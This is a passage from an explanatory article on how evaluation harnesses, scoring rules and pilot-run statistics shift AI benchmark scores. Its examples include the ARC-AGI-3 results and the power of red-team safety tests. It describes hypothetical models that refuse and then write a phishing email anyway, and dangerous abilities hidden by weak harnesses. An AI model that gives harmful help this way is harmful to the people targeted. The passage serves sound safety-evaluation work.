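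A gap between these protocols would also be hard to explain, because they differ in both the template and the examples. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests the template's effect alone, using only text. On 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in both conditions, adding the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially. So an evaluator can't assume that the protocol closest to ordinary chat gives the highest score.

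The study by Choi, Kim and Kim includes one direct measure of a mismatch between evaluation configurations. The language component of Molmo2-O scored 19.7 points below the published score of its text-only reference model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 10.6 points below the score they got by running the reference model themselves. Almost half of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing scores across two teams' configurations.

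The measured harm from training on images also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL lost 2.1 points on MMLU and 1.2 on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test. It lost 14.3 on GSM8K and 9.6 on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions, such as a minimum length. The harness scores MMLU and BoolQ by likelihood, while the other two require a written reply. An evaluator who ran only the likelihood benchmarks would conclude that the training had done little harm.

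The researchers conclude that the models lost the ability to follow exact output rules but kept their knowledge. They reject benchmark format as the explanation, partly because accuracy also fell on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice. This is weak evidence because the models still had to write out their GPQA answers for a parser to read. The coding results are better evidence because they show that writing out a reply doesn't always lower the score. The models wrote programs for the harness to run, and scores rose by an average of 7.3 points across five pairs of models.

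### Robots and undocumented settings

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, then outputs movements for a robot. Its harness has to translate between the model and a simulator, which adds many settings that a question-answering benchmark doesn't have. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a common harness, tried to reproduce published scores from six codebases, and found that a single undocumented setting could change the success rate by tens of points.

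| Mistake in the harness | Model and benchmark | Success when correct | Success with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source for the robot's own position | X-VLA on LIBERO | 97.8% | 42% |
| Different formula for rotations | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long | 95% | 56% |
| Different formula for rotations | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 83% |
| Gripper position missing from the input | GR00T on SimplerEnv | 30–55% | 0% |

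Confusing absolute positions with relative movements also reduced success to 0%. If a model outputs 0.3 to mean "move to the point 0.3 metres from the base", but the simulator interprets it as "move 0.3 metres further", the arm overshoots and drifts further with every step. Both kinds of command have seven numbers, so the software raises no error and the failure looks like the model's fault.

These large drops measure something different from the spread in Parupudi's experiment, because most of the robot settings are incorrect for the model, whereas an evaluator might defend any of Parupudi's 26 configurations. The robot setting closest to an ordinary choice is OpenVLA's image crop, which the model's paper doesn't document. Leaving it out lowers the score by about three points.

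After correcting the settings, the *vla-eval* team closely reproduced most published scores. On LIBERO, the six reproductions fell between 2.1 points below and 0.8 points above the reported figures. On SimplerEnv, one model scored 6.0 points below its published figure and another scored 8.0 points below. The standard SimplerEnv test has four tasks with 24 attempts each, so the typical error is about five points and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The team found the mistakes by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code. Outsiders may be unable to do this for closed models because it requires access to the code.

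### All or nothing, or credit for each step

When a model acts over many steps, the harness also needs a rule for scoring partly completed tasks. Suppose an assistant has to copy figures from a scanned invoice into a spreadsheet, correct a total and email the file, which takes ten steps. If it does nine steps correctly but emails the file to the wrong person, full-completion scoring gives it no credit, while partial scoring gives it 90%.

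If each step succeeds independently with probability $q$, the expected partial score is $q$ and the chance of full completion is $q^{10}$.

| Chance of success per step | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 90% to 95% per step adds five points under one rule and 25 under the other. A reader who doesn't know which rule applies could think the same improvement is small or very large.

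The robot benchmark CALVIN uses a form of partial credit, giving the robot five tasks in a row and reporting the average number completed before the first failure. In the *vla-eval* reproduction, X-VLA averaged 4.30 tasks (86% of the maximum) and DB-CogACT averaged 4.02 (80%), a gap of about six points. If every task were equally difficult, the models would complete all five about 77% and 69% of the time, and the gap would be about nine points.

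Full completion is the better measure for someone who needs the whole job done. Partial scoring is better for detecting an ability before it becomes reliable, though it can also give credit for steps of little value, such as opening the right program. In a safety test, a low full-completion score can be falsely reassuring, because a model that carries out nine of ten steps in a cyberattack scores zero even if the person using it could easily do the last one.

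### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the goal and rules by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter.

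The two harnesses manage the model's memory differently. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue from earlier work. Suppose a model infers that it must touch a blue tile to open a door. If it doesn't write this down, it may have to rediscover the rule in the standard harness, whereas with the adapter the reasoning behind the rule can still be available.

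Games of this kind quickly fill a model's context window. ARC Prize's instructions for running the benchmark specify coordinates from 0 to 63 in each direction, so a full frame has 4,096 cells. 100 frames written as text would take about 400,000 tokens at one token per cell.

The run with the adapter scored higher but cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter was also about 3.7 times as fast on the cases that both harnesses solved.

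Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges that it also made this comparison. When both models use the standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

That might suggest that the model accounts for 54.9 points and the harness for the other 37.2, but the split depends on which model one uses to measure the harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled its scores with Sol. If that applies to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%:

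| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% |

The harness adds about 16 points to Sol's score, which leaves about 77 points for the difference between the models. This estimate is rough because OpenAI ran its own test and may have used different games, but it counts against the claim in TNW's headline. Sol apparently scored far below Astra even with similar context management, so the 99.9% needed both the model and the harness.

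ARC Prize holds that the two harnesses measure different things and reports their results separately. The standard harness gives models from different companies the same minimal interface, so it is the fairer basis for a ranking. The adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. But outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder to find out how the model solved a game.

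### Whether the model sees the game

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is not necessarily evidence of good vision, because a harness could send the model each frame of the coloured board as a picture or as text. The board has 64 by 64 cells, so it is easy to write out as a grid of symbols. ARC Prize distinguishes its two harnesses by how they handle memory, but that does not show whether they send pictures or text.

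ARC Prize's announcement of its first 2026 milestone prize describes a winning entry that gives a small open model both a rendered picture and a text grid, along with a tool for zooming into parts of the board. The model chooses among them as it plays. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the Strands harness without screenshots. The gap between Astra's two scores is therefore evidence about memory in long tasks. The gap may not carry over to questions about photographs, which a model usually answers after one request.

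In the Strands result, the company gives Opus 5 a score of 99.95% with its own harness, compared with 30.16% in the published results. The harness lets the model run commands and search files, so the model can write a program to keep track of the game. But this is a company's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. Developers who can practise on a set of games may also adapt their harness to those games without noticing.

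### Reasoning effort and tools on image questions

More reasoning seems to help on most image benchmarks. Stevens, in *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, compiled published scores for small models and found that reasoning tokens reliably improve most of them, even though the models reason in words, not images. Selch and colleagues found the same in a more controlled test, in which turning off one model's reasoning lowered its score by 8.9 points.

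This seems to conflict with the *Promptception* results, in which most open models did slightly worse when the prompt let them write before answering. The most likely explanation is that those older models, which had no dedicated reasoning mode, had not been trained to reason usefully before answering.

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to high increased its score with the adapter by 3.2 points, from 96.7% to 99.9%. Only 3.3 points were left to gain, so this result is weak evidence of how much reasoning effort matters. The same change could matter far more on a harder benchmark.

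Tools can change what a model receives as well as how it reasons. In the earlier example of the shop door, a limit of 1,024 pixels on the longer edge shrank the digits from 40 pixels to 10. If the model can crop the original photograph with a tool, a 1,000-pixel crop around the door fits within the limit and keeps the digits 40 pixels tall. A score with such a tool measures whether the model can locate the relevant area as well as read the digits, so it isn't comparable with a score for the resized photograph alone.

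Readers of published tables need to know each model's tool access and reasoning setting. If one developer's model was tested with a cropping tool and high reasoning effort, and a competitor's model with neither, the results can't show which model interprets images better.

### What a low score leaves open

A model's score under one configuration is a lower limit on what it could reach under a better one. If an evaluator tries configurations $c_1$ to $c_k$, then

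$$\max_{i \le k}\,\theta_m(c_i) \;\le\; \max_{c}\,\theta_m(c)$$

where the right side covers every configuration that anyone could devise. Trying more of them can raise the left side, but no number of failures proves that the two sides are equal. An evaluator who had tested Astra only with the standard harness could have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond it. That would have been wrong, because the same model came close to a perfect score with different context management.

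The choice of harness matters most when people use a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a model might fail to find a security flaw because the harness discards its notes after every 20 steps. An attacker whose harness keeps the notes may succeed with the same model.

A low score is more informative if the evaluator finds out why the model failed. A model that ran out of context or misused a tool may improve with a better harness. Failure is better evidence of a real limit when the model had all the relevant information and considered the right approach but still reached the wrong conclusion. Testing the developer's recommended setup also helps, as does checking whether the score is still rising with more tokens. If several quite different harnesses give the same low score, a hidden ability is less likely, though not impossible.

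A high score can also reflect knowledge built into the harness. If the harness's developers have written in the rules of a game, the model doesn't have to discover them. The score then measures the model and harness together, and a weaker model might do nearly as well with the same harness.

### The case for testing under ordinary use

Strong elicitation is also the wrong choice for many purposes. A hospital that plans to use a model through a standard chat window needs the error rate of that product, even if engineers could halve it with a custom harness that the hospital won't have. Elaborate harnesses also take time and money to build, and a comparison is less fair if the evaluator spends more effort on one model than on another.

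However, people don't always use models through a minimal harness. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to developers, so for some products the adapter may be closer to normal use than ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness with image tools may also be closer to normal use if the product can crop a photograph by itself.

The right setup for a safety test depends on the kind of harm. The number of accidents depends on how most people use a system, so a test under ordinary settings gives the better estimate. Deliberate misuse depends on what a few determined people can achieve when they choose their own tools, prompts and reasoning settings.

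## Why a small pilot run can differ from the full evaluation

Running a whole benchmark can be slow. According to the running times in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), evaluating Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 33 image datasets takes about 167 hours on an H100 graphics card. Evaluators therefore often start with a pilot run, which uses only a few items. They may reduce the computation further by shortening the replies or using a simpler judge.

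Suppose a model scores 70% in a pilot and 61% in the full evaluation. The pilot's items may have been easier by luck. The evaluator may also have chosen them in a way that favours easy items, such as taking the start of a file that lists easier items first. Or the pilot may have used different settings and so measured something else. Adding more items reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a difference in settings, and it corrects a biased selection only if the new items come from the parts of the benchmark that the pilot left out.

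### How far luck can move a score

If 10 of 50 harmful requests succeed in a pilot, the ASR is 20%, but another random set of 50 would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the long-run rate. If the evaluator drew many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$, it runs between

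$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes | Requests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 40 | 200 | 20% | 15–26% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 18–23% |

A pilot rate of 20% on 50 requests is compatible with a full-run rate of 30%. Running 20 times as many requests makes the confidence interval only about 4.5 times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

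Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For answers marked right or wrong it is

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

This works for benchmarks with many questions, but it breaks down in a pilot with no successes, where it gives an error of zero.

Asking each question several times also reduces the error, but only the part that comes from random variation in the replies. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but further repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. For the same total number of answers, adding new questions reduces the error more than repeating old ones. In this case, 100 questions answered once give a standard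 error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.8 for 50 questions answered twice.

### When a pilot finds nothing

A pilot with no harmful answers is easy to misread. As with repeated attempts, $n$ independent requests that each succeed with probability $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 2%, a pilot of 50 requests finds nothing 36% of the time. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

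$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 requests this is 5.8%, so a clean pilot still allows a rate of nearly 6%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these formulas to text-only safety tests. The table compares a pilot of 50 requests with the 520 in AdvBench. Its last column gives the number of requests needed to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%.

| True harm rate | 50 requests find nothing | 520 requests find nothing | Requests needed |
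|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | under 0.01% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% | 29,956 |

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either a high value $p_u$ or a low value $p_s$. A clean result on $n$ requests multiplies the odds of the high value by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

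Suppose the true rate is either 2% or 1%. Fifty clean requests multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.60, so someone who began with even odds would still give it a 38% chance. After 520 clean requests the multiplier is about 0.005, which nearly rules out the higher rate.

A run with no harmful answers can be stronger or weaker evidence than a run with one, depending on how rare harmful answers are. If the run has 520 requests and the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, seeing no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Seeing one multiplies them by 1.54, which is stronger evidence. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, seeing none is the stronger evidence. Even one harmful answer would then favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate.

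Kaur uses these results to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Benchmarks can support useful claims about common harms, but a test that finds no failures provides almost no evidence about very rare ones. The mathematics, which Kaur acknowledges is old and simple, assumes independent trials, so a hundred messages from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as a single trial.

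A skilled expert may still be more useful than many fixed requests. If an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, the odds that a model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine after one failed campaign. By Kaur's calculation, matching this would take about 4,400 fixed requests with no harmful responses, if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. But the evaluator has to know how often the campaign succeeds against both kinds of model, which a high ASR alone doesn't show.

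Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites found that most have enough items to make a false all-clear unlikely at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough at 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more data. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench would detect the difference 23% of the time, and one on the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would detect it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 requests per model. The audit considers only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates. One of the suites tests whether models refuse safe requests and another is multiple choice, so these figures don't measure the quality of the suites.

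In a preliminary review of nine documents in which developers describe their models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the rate per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response, which matters most to users, therefore cannot be calculated.

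### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models answer the same 100 image questions. Model A gets 70 right and model B gets 64. They are both right or both wrong on 82 questions, A alone is right on 12, and B alone is right on 6.

Only the 18 disagreements are evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time ($p \approx 0.24$). The 6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that A is better. With the same proportions on 1,000 questions, the split would be 120 to 60, which would almost never happen by chance if the models were equally good.

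Pairing also reduces the standard error of the gap. It would be 6.6 points if the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. Taking the difference on each question lowers it to 4.2, because easy questions tend to be easy for both models. The 95% interval for the gap is still wide, at about −2 to +14 points. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever two models answer the same questions, and estimates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. That estimate depends on the assumed correlation between the two models' scores.

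Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all pairs, so an evaluator can't quietly test only the pair that looked best.

### Several questions about one image

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but image benchmarks often ask several questions about one picture. If a photograph is too dark, a model may miss all five questions about it. The usual correction divides the number of questions by the design effect

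$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of questions per image and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same image. Suppose a pilot has 100 questions about 20 photographs and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the pilot is worth about 45 independent questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 7.3.

The correction can be large. Miller measured it with Anthropic models on text benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Liu and Lao's attack experiment may be a more extreme case, because its thousands of pairs of replies came from only seven images.

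Rewordings of the same question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all versions of each kept together. It also cites Messing, who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the correct size, an interval labelled 95% contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

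### Which items a limit option selects

All of this assumes that the pilot's items are a random sample. Many harnesses have an option that limits the number of items, but it often takes them from the start of the file. According to lmms-eval's *User Guide*, the option evaluates the first X items, or the first X percent, of each task. EvalScope works the same way, and NVIDIA's wrapper for VLMEvalKit passes its limit on as a setting called "first-n".

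Benchmark files often group items by subject, source or difficulty. In the earlier example, a model scores 80% on 900 easy items and 40% on 100 hard ones, or 76% overall. If the easy items come first, a pilot on the first 100 items has an expected score of 80%, and so does a pilot on the first 900. A random sample of 100 would include about ten hard items and have the correct expected score of 76%.

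A per-task limit can also distort the mix. If the easy and hard items form two tasks, a limit of 50 selects 50 from each. The expected pooled score is then 60%, because hard items make up half of the pilot instead of a tenth.

The developers of these tools intend the option mainly for testing. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, from the documentation for the text-model harness lm-evaluation-harness, warns that results from limited runs "should never be reported as benchmark scores". The lmms-eval user guide describes that tool's limit option as useful for debugging.

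Evaluators have better ways to choose a small sample. Lighteval can shuffle items as well as limit their number, according to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*. lm-evaluation-harness's *entry points* describes a separate setting that lists which examples to run, so an evaluator can pick them at random beforehand.

When Li and colleagues tested the detection of flawed requests, Gemini-3-Pro's detection rate was 6.7 points lower on the 300-item subset than on the full benchmark. A random subset of that size would typically be off by about 2.7 points, and would be off by 6.7 points or more only about 1% of the time. The gap may be due to chance, but a different mix of items in the subset seems more likely.

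### Choosing the most informative items

An evaluator can select items that separate strong models from weak ones, rather than sampling at random. Joshi and colleagues built DatBench this way from the 33 datasets mentioned above, using the answers of 27 vision-language models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters.

They first cleaned the data. They turned multiple-choice questions into free-answer ones where possible, removed questions that models could answer without the image, and had GPT-5.2 check the items that every model got wrong. They then ranked the remaining items by the point-biserial correlation

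$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the item right, $M_0$ is the average for those that got it wrong, $s$ is the standard deviation of the overall scores, and $q$ is the share of models that got it right.

Suppose four models have overall scores of 80, 70, 50 and 40. An item that only the top two get right has a correlation of 0.95 with overall score, and DatBench would favour it. An item that only the best and worst models get right has a correlation of zero. If only the bottom two get it right, the correlation is −0.95, which may mean that the answer key is wrong. An item that every model fails can't separate them, but DatBench reserved up to 20% of each subset for such items, if GPT-5.2 confirmed that they were valid, because future models might solve them.

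Evaluation on DatBench is 13 times as fast as on the original datasets on average, and up to 50 times as fast. The best 40% of items retain about 90% of the total discriminative power, which is the sum of the items' correlations, while a random 40% would retain only 40%. This comparison favours DatBench because it selected the items by the same correlations that make up the total. A stricter test would select the items using one group of models and measure how well those items separate the models in another group.

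Preserving the overall ranking is also an easy test. Joshi and colleagues point out that even random subsets do it well, since models with 1 billion parameters are usually far behind those with 8 billion. Close comparisons are harder to preserve, as their own scores for general image questions show:

| Model | Original datasets | Cleaned full set | DatBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 59.8% | 63.7% |
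| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.8% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.6% | 59.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 63.5% | 41.7% | 12.7% |

InternVL2-2B scores lowest of these models on all three sets, but the top model varies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.3 points on the cleaned full set and trails it by 6.9 on the subset. Large gaps are also wider on the subset, where Qwen3-VL-8B leads InternVL2-2B by 51 points, compared with 18 on the cleaned full set. A developer can use the subset to check whether a change has helped, but not to estimate the size of the improvement on the full benchmark.

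The change of format makes DatBench scores even less comparable with the originals. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5% when the researchers removed the answer options. This 37-point drop is larger than the "up to 35%" in the paper's abstract, which may refer to the model with the best multiple-choice score. That model lost nearly 35 points. A language model judged the free-form answers, so the drop reflects a new scoring rule as well as a harder task.

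Joshi and colleagues recommend the subset for repeated tests during development and the full cleaned set for final results. They also expect the most informative items to change for larger models. Parupudi's text-only results suggest another risk, since the questions that separated neighbouring models were often the ones whose answers changed with the harness.

### When cheaper settings measure something else

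Suppose a safety team has 1,000 harmful requests with screenshots, like the phishing request in the first section. For the pilot, the team allows one attempt per request, limits replies to 60 tokens and uses a keyword judge. The full run allows ten attempts and 1,000 tokens, and uses a rubric judge. Suppose also that one full-length reply to each request would fall into these groups:

| Reply | Share | Keyword judge | Rubric judge |
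|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and gives no help | 80% | Failure | Failure |
| Describes the screenshot but gives no help | 10% | Success | Failure |
| Writes the email immediately | 4% | Success | Success |
| Refuses at length, then writes the email anyway | 6% | Failure | Success |

The effect of reply length on ASR depends on the judge. The pilot, which uses short replies and the keyword judge, has an expected ASR of 14%. Allowing longer replies does not change this rate, because the keyword judge still finds the refusal phrases. Switching to the rubric judge as well lowers it to 10%. With the rubric judge, allowing longer replies raises the rate from 4% to 10%, assuming that an unfinished email still counts.

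Ten attempts could leave the rate at 10% or raise it to as much as 65%, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

The pilot's 14% is close to the one-attempt rate of 10% only by coincidence. Ten of every 14 successes the pilot counts are false alarms, and it misses six of every ten real successes. Sending all 1,000 requests with the pilot's settings would give a narrow interval of about 12–16%, but for the wrong quantity.

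Turning off reasoning to shorten a pilot run can raise or lower accuracy. By the published running times, Qwen3-VL-8B takes about 39 hours on the 33 datasets without reasoning and 167 with it. On DatBench, the reasoning version scored higher in mathematics (43.3% against 35.9%) but much lower at reading text in photographs (26.0% against 54.4%). A pilot without reasoning would therefore underestimate the reasoning version's accuracy in mathematics and overestimate its accuracy at reading text.

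Lowering the temperature to make a pilot less noisy can also change the score. Miller advises against it unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right is uniformly distributed across questions between one third and 1. Its average accuracy is 67%, but greedy decoding raises this to 75%. The model then always gets a question right if its chance was better than even, and always gets the others wrong.

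### Why more items do not average out the prompt

Adding more items while keeping the same prompt gives a more precise score for that prompt. If the aim is to estimate accuracy across reasonable prompts, the choice of prompt is another source of error, and more items don't reduce it.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between prompts. With $n$ items and $k$ randomly chosen prompts, and ignoring any tendency of particular prompts to help on particular items, the standard error is about

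$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 60% and the standard deviation between prompts is 3 points. That is a plausible value, since the deviations between prompts for five models in *Promptception* ranged from about 2 to 5 points. The standard errors would then be:

| Items | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,500 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
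| 15,000 | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |

With one prompt, increasing the number of items from 1,500 to 15,000 reduces the error by only 0.3 points. Using ten prompts on the original 1,500 items halves the error. This doesn't have to require more model runs, because the evaluator can give each prompt to a different tenth of the items, as the Russian-language benchmark MERA Multi does.

In a pilot of 150 items, the choice of items is still the larger source of error, so using ten prompts reduces the error only a little. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those evaluators might reasonably use. Ten near-copies of one prompt would reduce the error much less.

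### Moving from a pilot to the full run

This procedure keeps the three causes apart and uses the pilot to plan the full evaluation:

1. Decide what the full run must be able to show, such as a 3-point gap between two models or a harm rate below 1%. Choose the settings that match this claim.
2. Run about ten items to check that the software works, and discard the scores.
3. Draw the pilot items at random from every category, in proportion to its size, and record which ones they are. If several questions share an image, draw whole images with all their questions.
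4. Run the pilot with the settings planned for the full evaluation, including the judge, the length limit and the attempt budget.
5. Read a sample of the replies. Count unreadable answers, replies that reached the length limit and mistakes by the judge, then fix the causes.
6. Use the variation in the pilot to calculate how many items the full run needs.
7. Fix the settings before the full run. If the pilot led to any change in the prompt or scoring, leave its items out of the final score.
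8. Report the number of items, images, prompts and attempts along with the confidence interval.

Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, such as all the questions about an image, for a subset used to estimate variation, because a pilot with one question per image can't be used to measure how strongly results on the same image are related. An evaluator who wants only the most precise score from a fixed number of questions will usually get it by spreading them over more images.

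For the sample size, let $v$ be the variance of the difference between two models on a single item, and $\delta$ the smallest gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

In the 100-question comparison above, the models disagreed on 18% of questions, so $v$ is about 0.18. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,570 independent questions. The interval for the share of disagreements is 12–27%, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,300. With a design effect of 2.2, the central estimate rises to about 3,450 questions.

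The evaluator shouldn't simply use the pilot's 6-point gap as $\delta$. People are more likely to follow up a pilot when its result is promising, and promising results are often too high by luck. If the 6-point gap is too high, a full run planned around it would be too small.

If the pilot and full run still disagree, the evaluator can check how the pilot's items scored in the full run. Suppose the pilot in the example at the start of this section had 100 items and the full run had 1,000. If the same 100 items score 69% in the full run, the settings made little difference and the other 900 items were harder. If they score 61%, the change probably came from the settings, or from random variation between runs if the model samples its replies.

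If the other items were harder, the pilot may have drawn easier ones by chance. A random sample of 100 items has a typical error of almost five points at this level of accuracy, so a nine-point gap is unusual but possible. If the pilot items came from the start of the file, the evaluator should compare their mix of subjects with the rest of the benchmark before attributing the gap to chance.

### What pilots do well

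A pilot is a good way to find common faults in the harness. If the parser fails on 10% of replies, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one failure and will contain five on average. Reading the sampled replies can reveal a missing image, a chat template applied twice or a reply that stops before the answer, none of which a confidence interval would show. A pilot also shows how many tokens the replies use, so the evaluator can estimate the cost of the full run and choose a sensible length limit.

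A small pilot run can be enough to show a large difference. If two models answer the same 100 questions, and only model A is right on 30 of them while only model B is right on 5, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.00002$). A developer choosing between those two models for the same kind of task may not need a larger test.

In safety testing, a pilot is more useful when it finds a harmful answer than when it doesn't. If the evaluator can reproduce the answer and a person confirms that it is harmful, the pilot has shown that the system can produce it, even if 50 requests are too few to estimate how often it does so.
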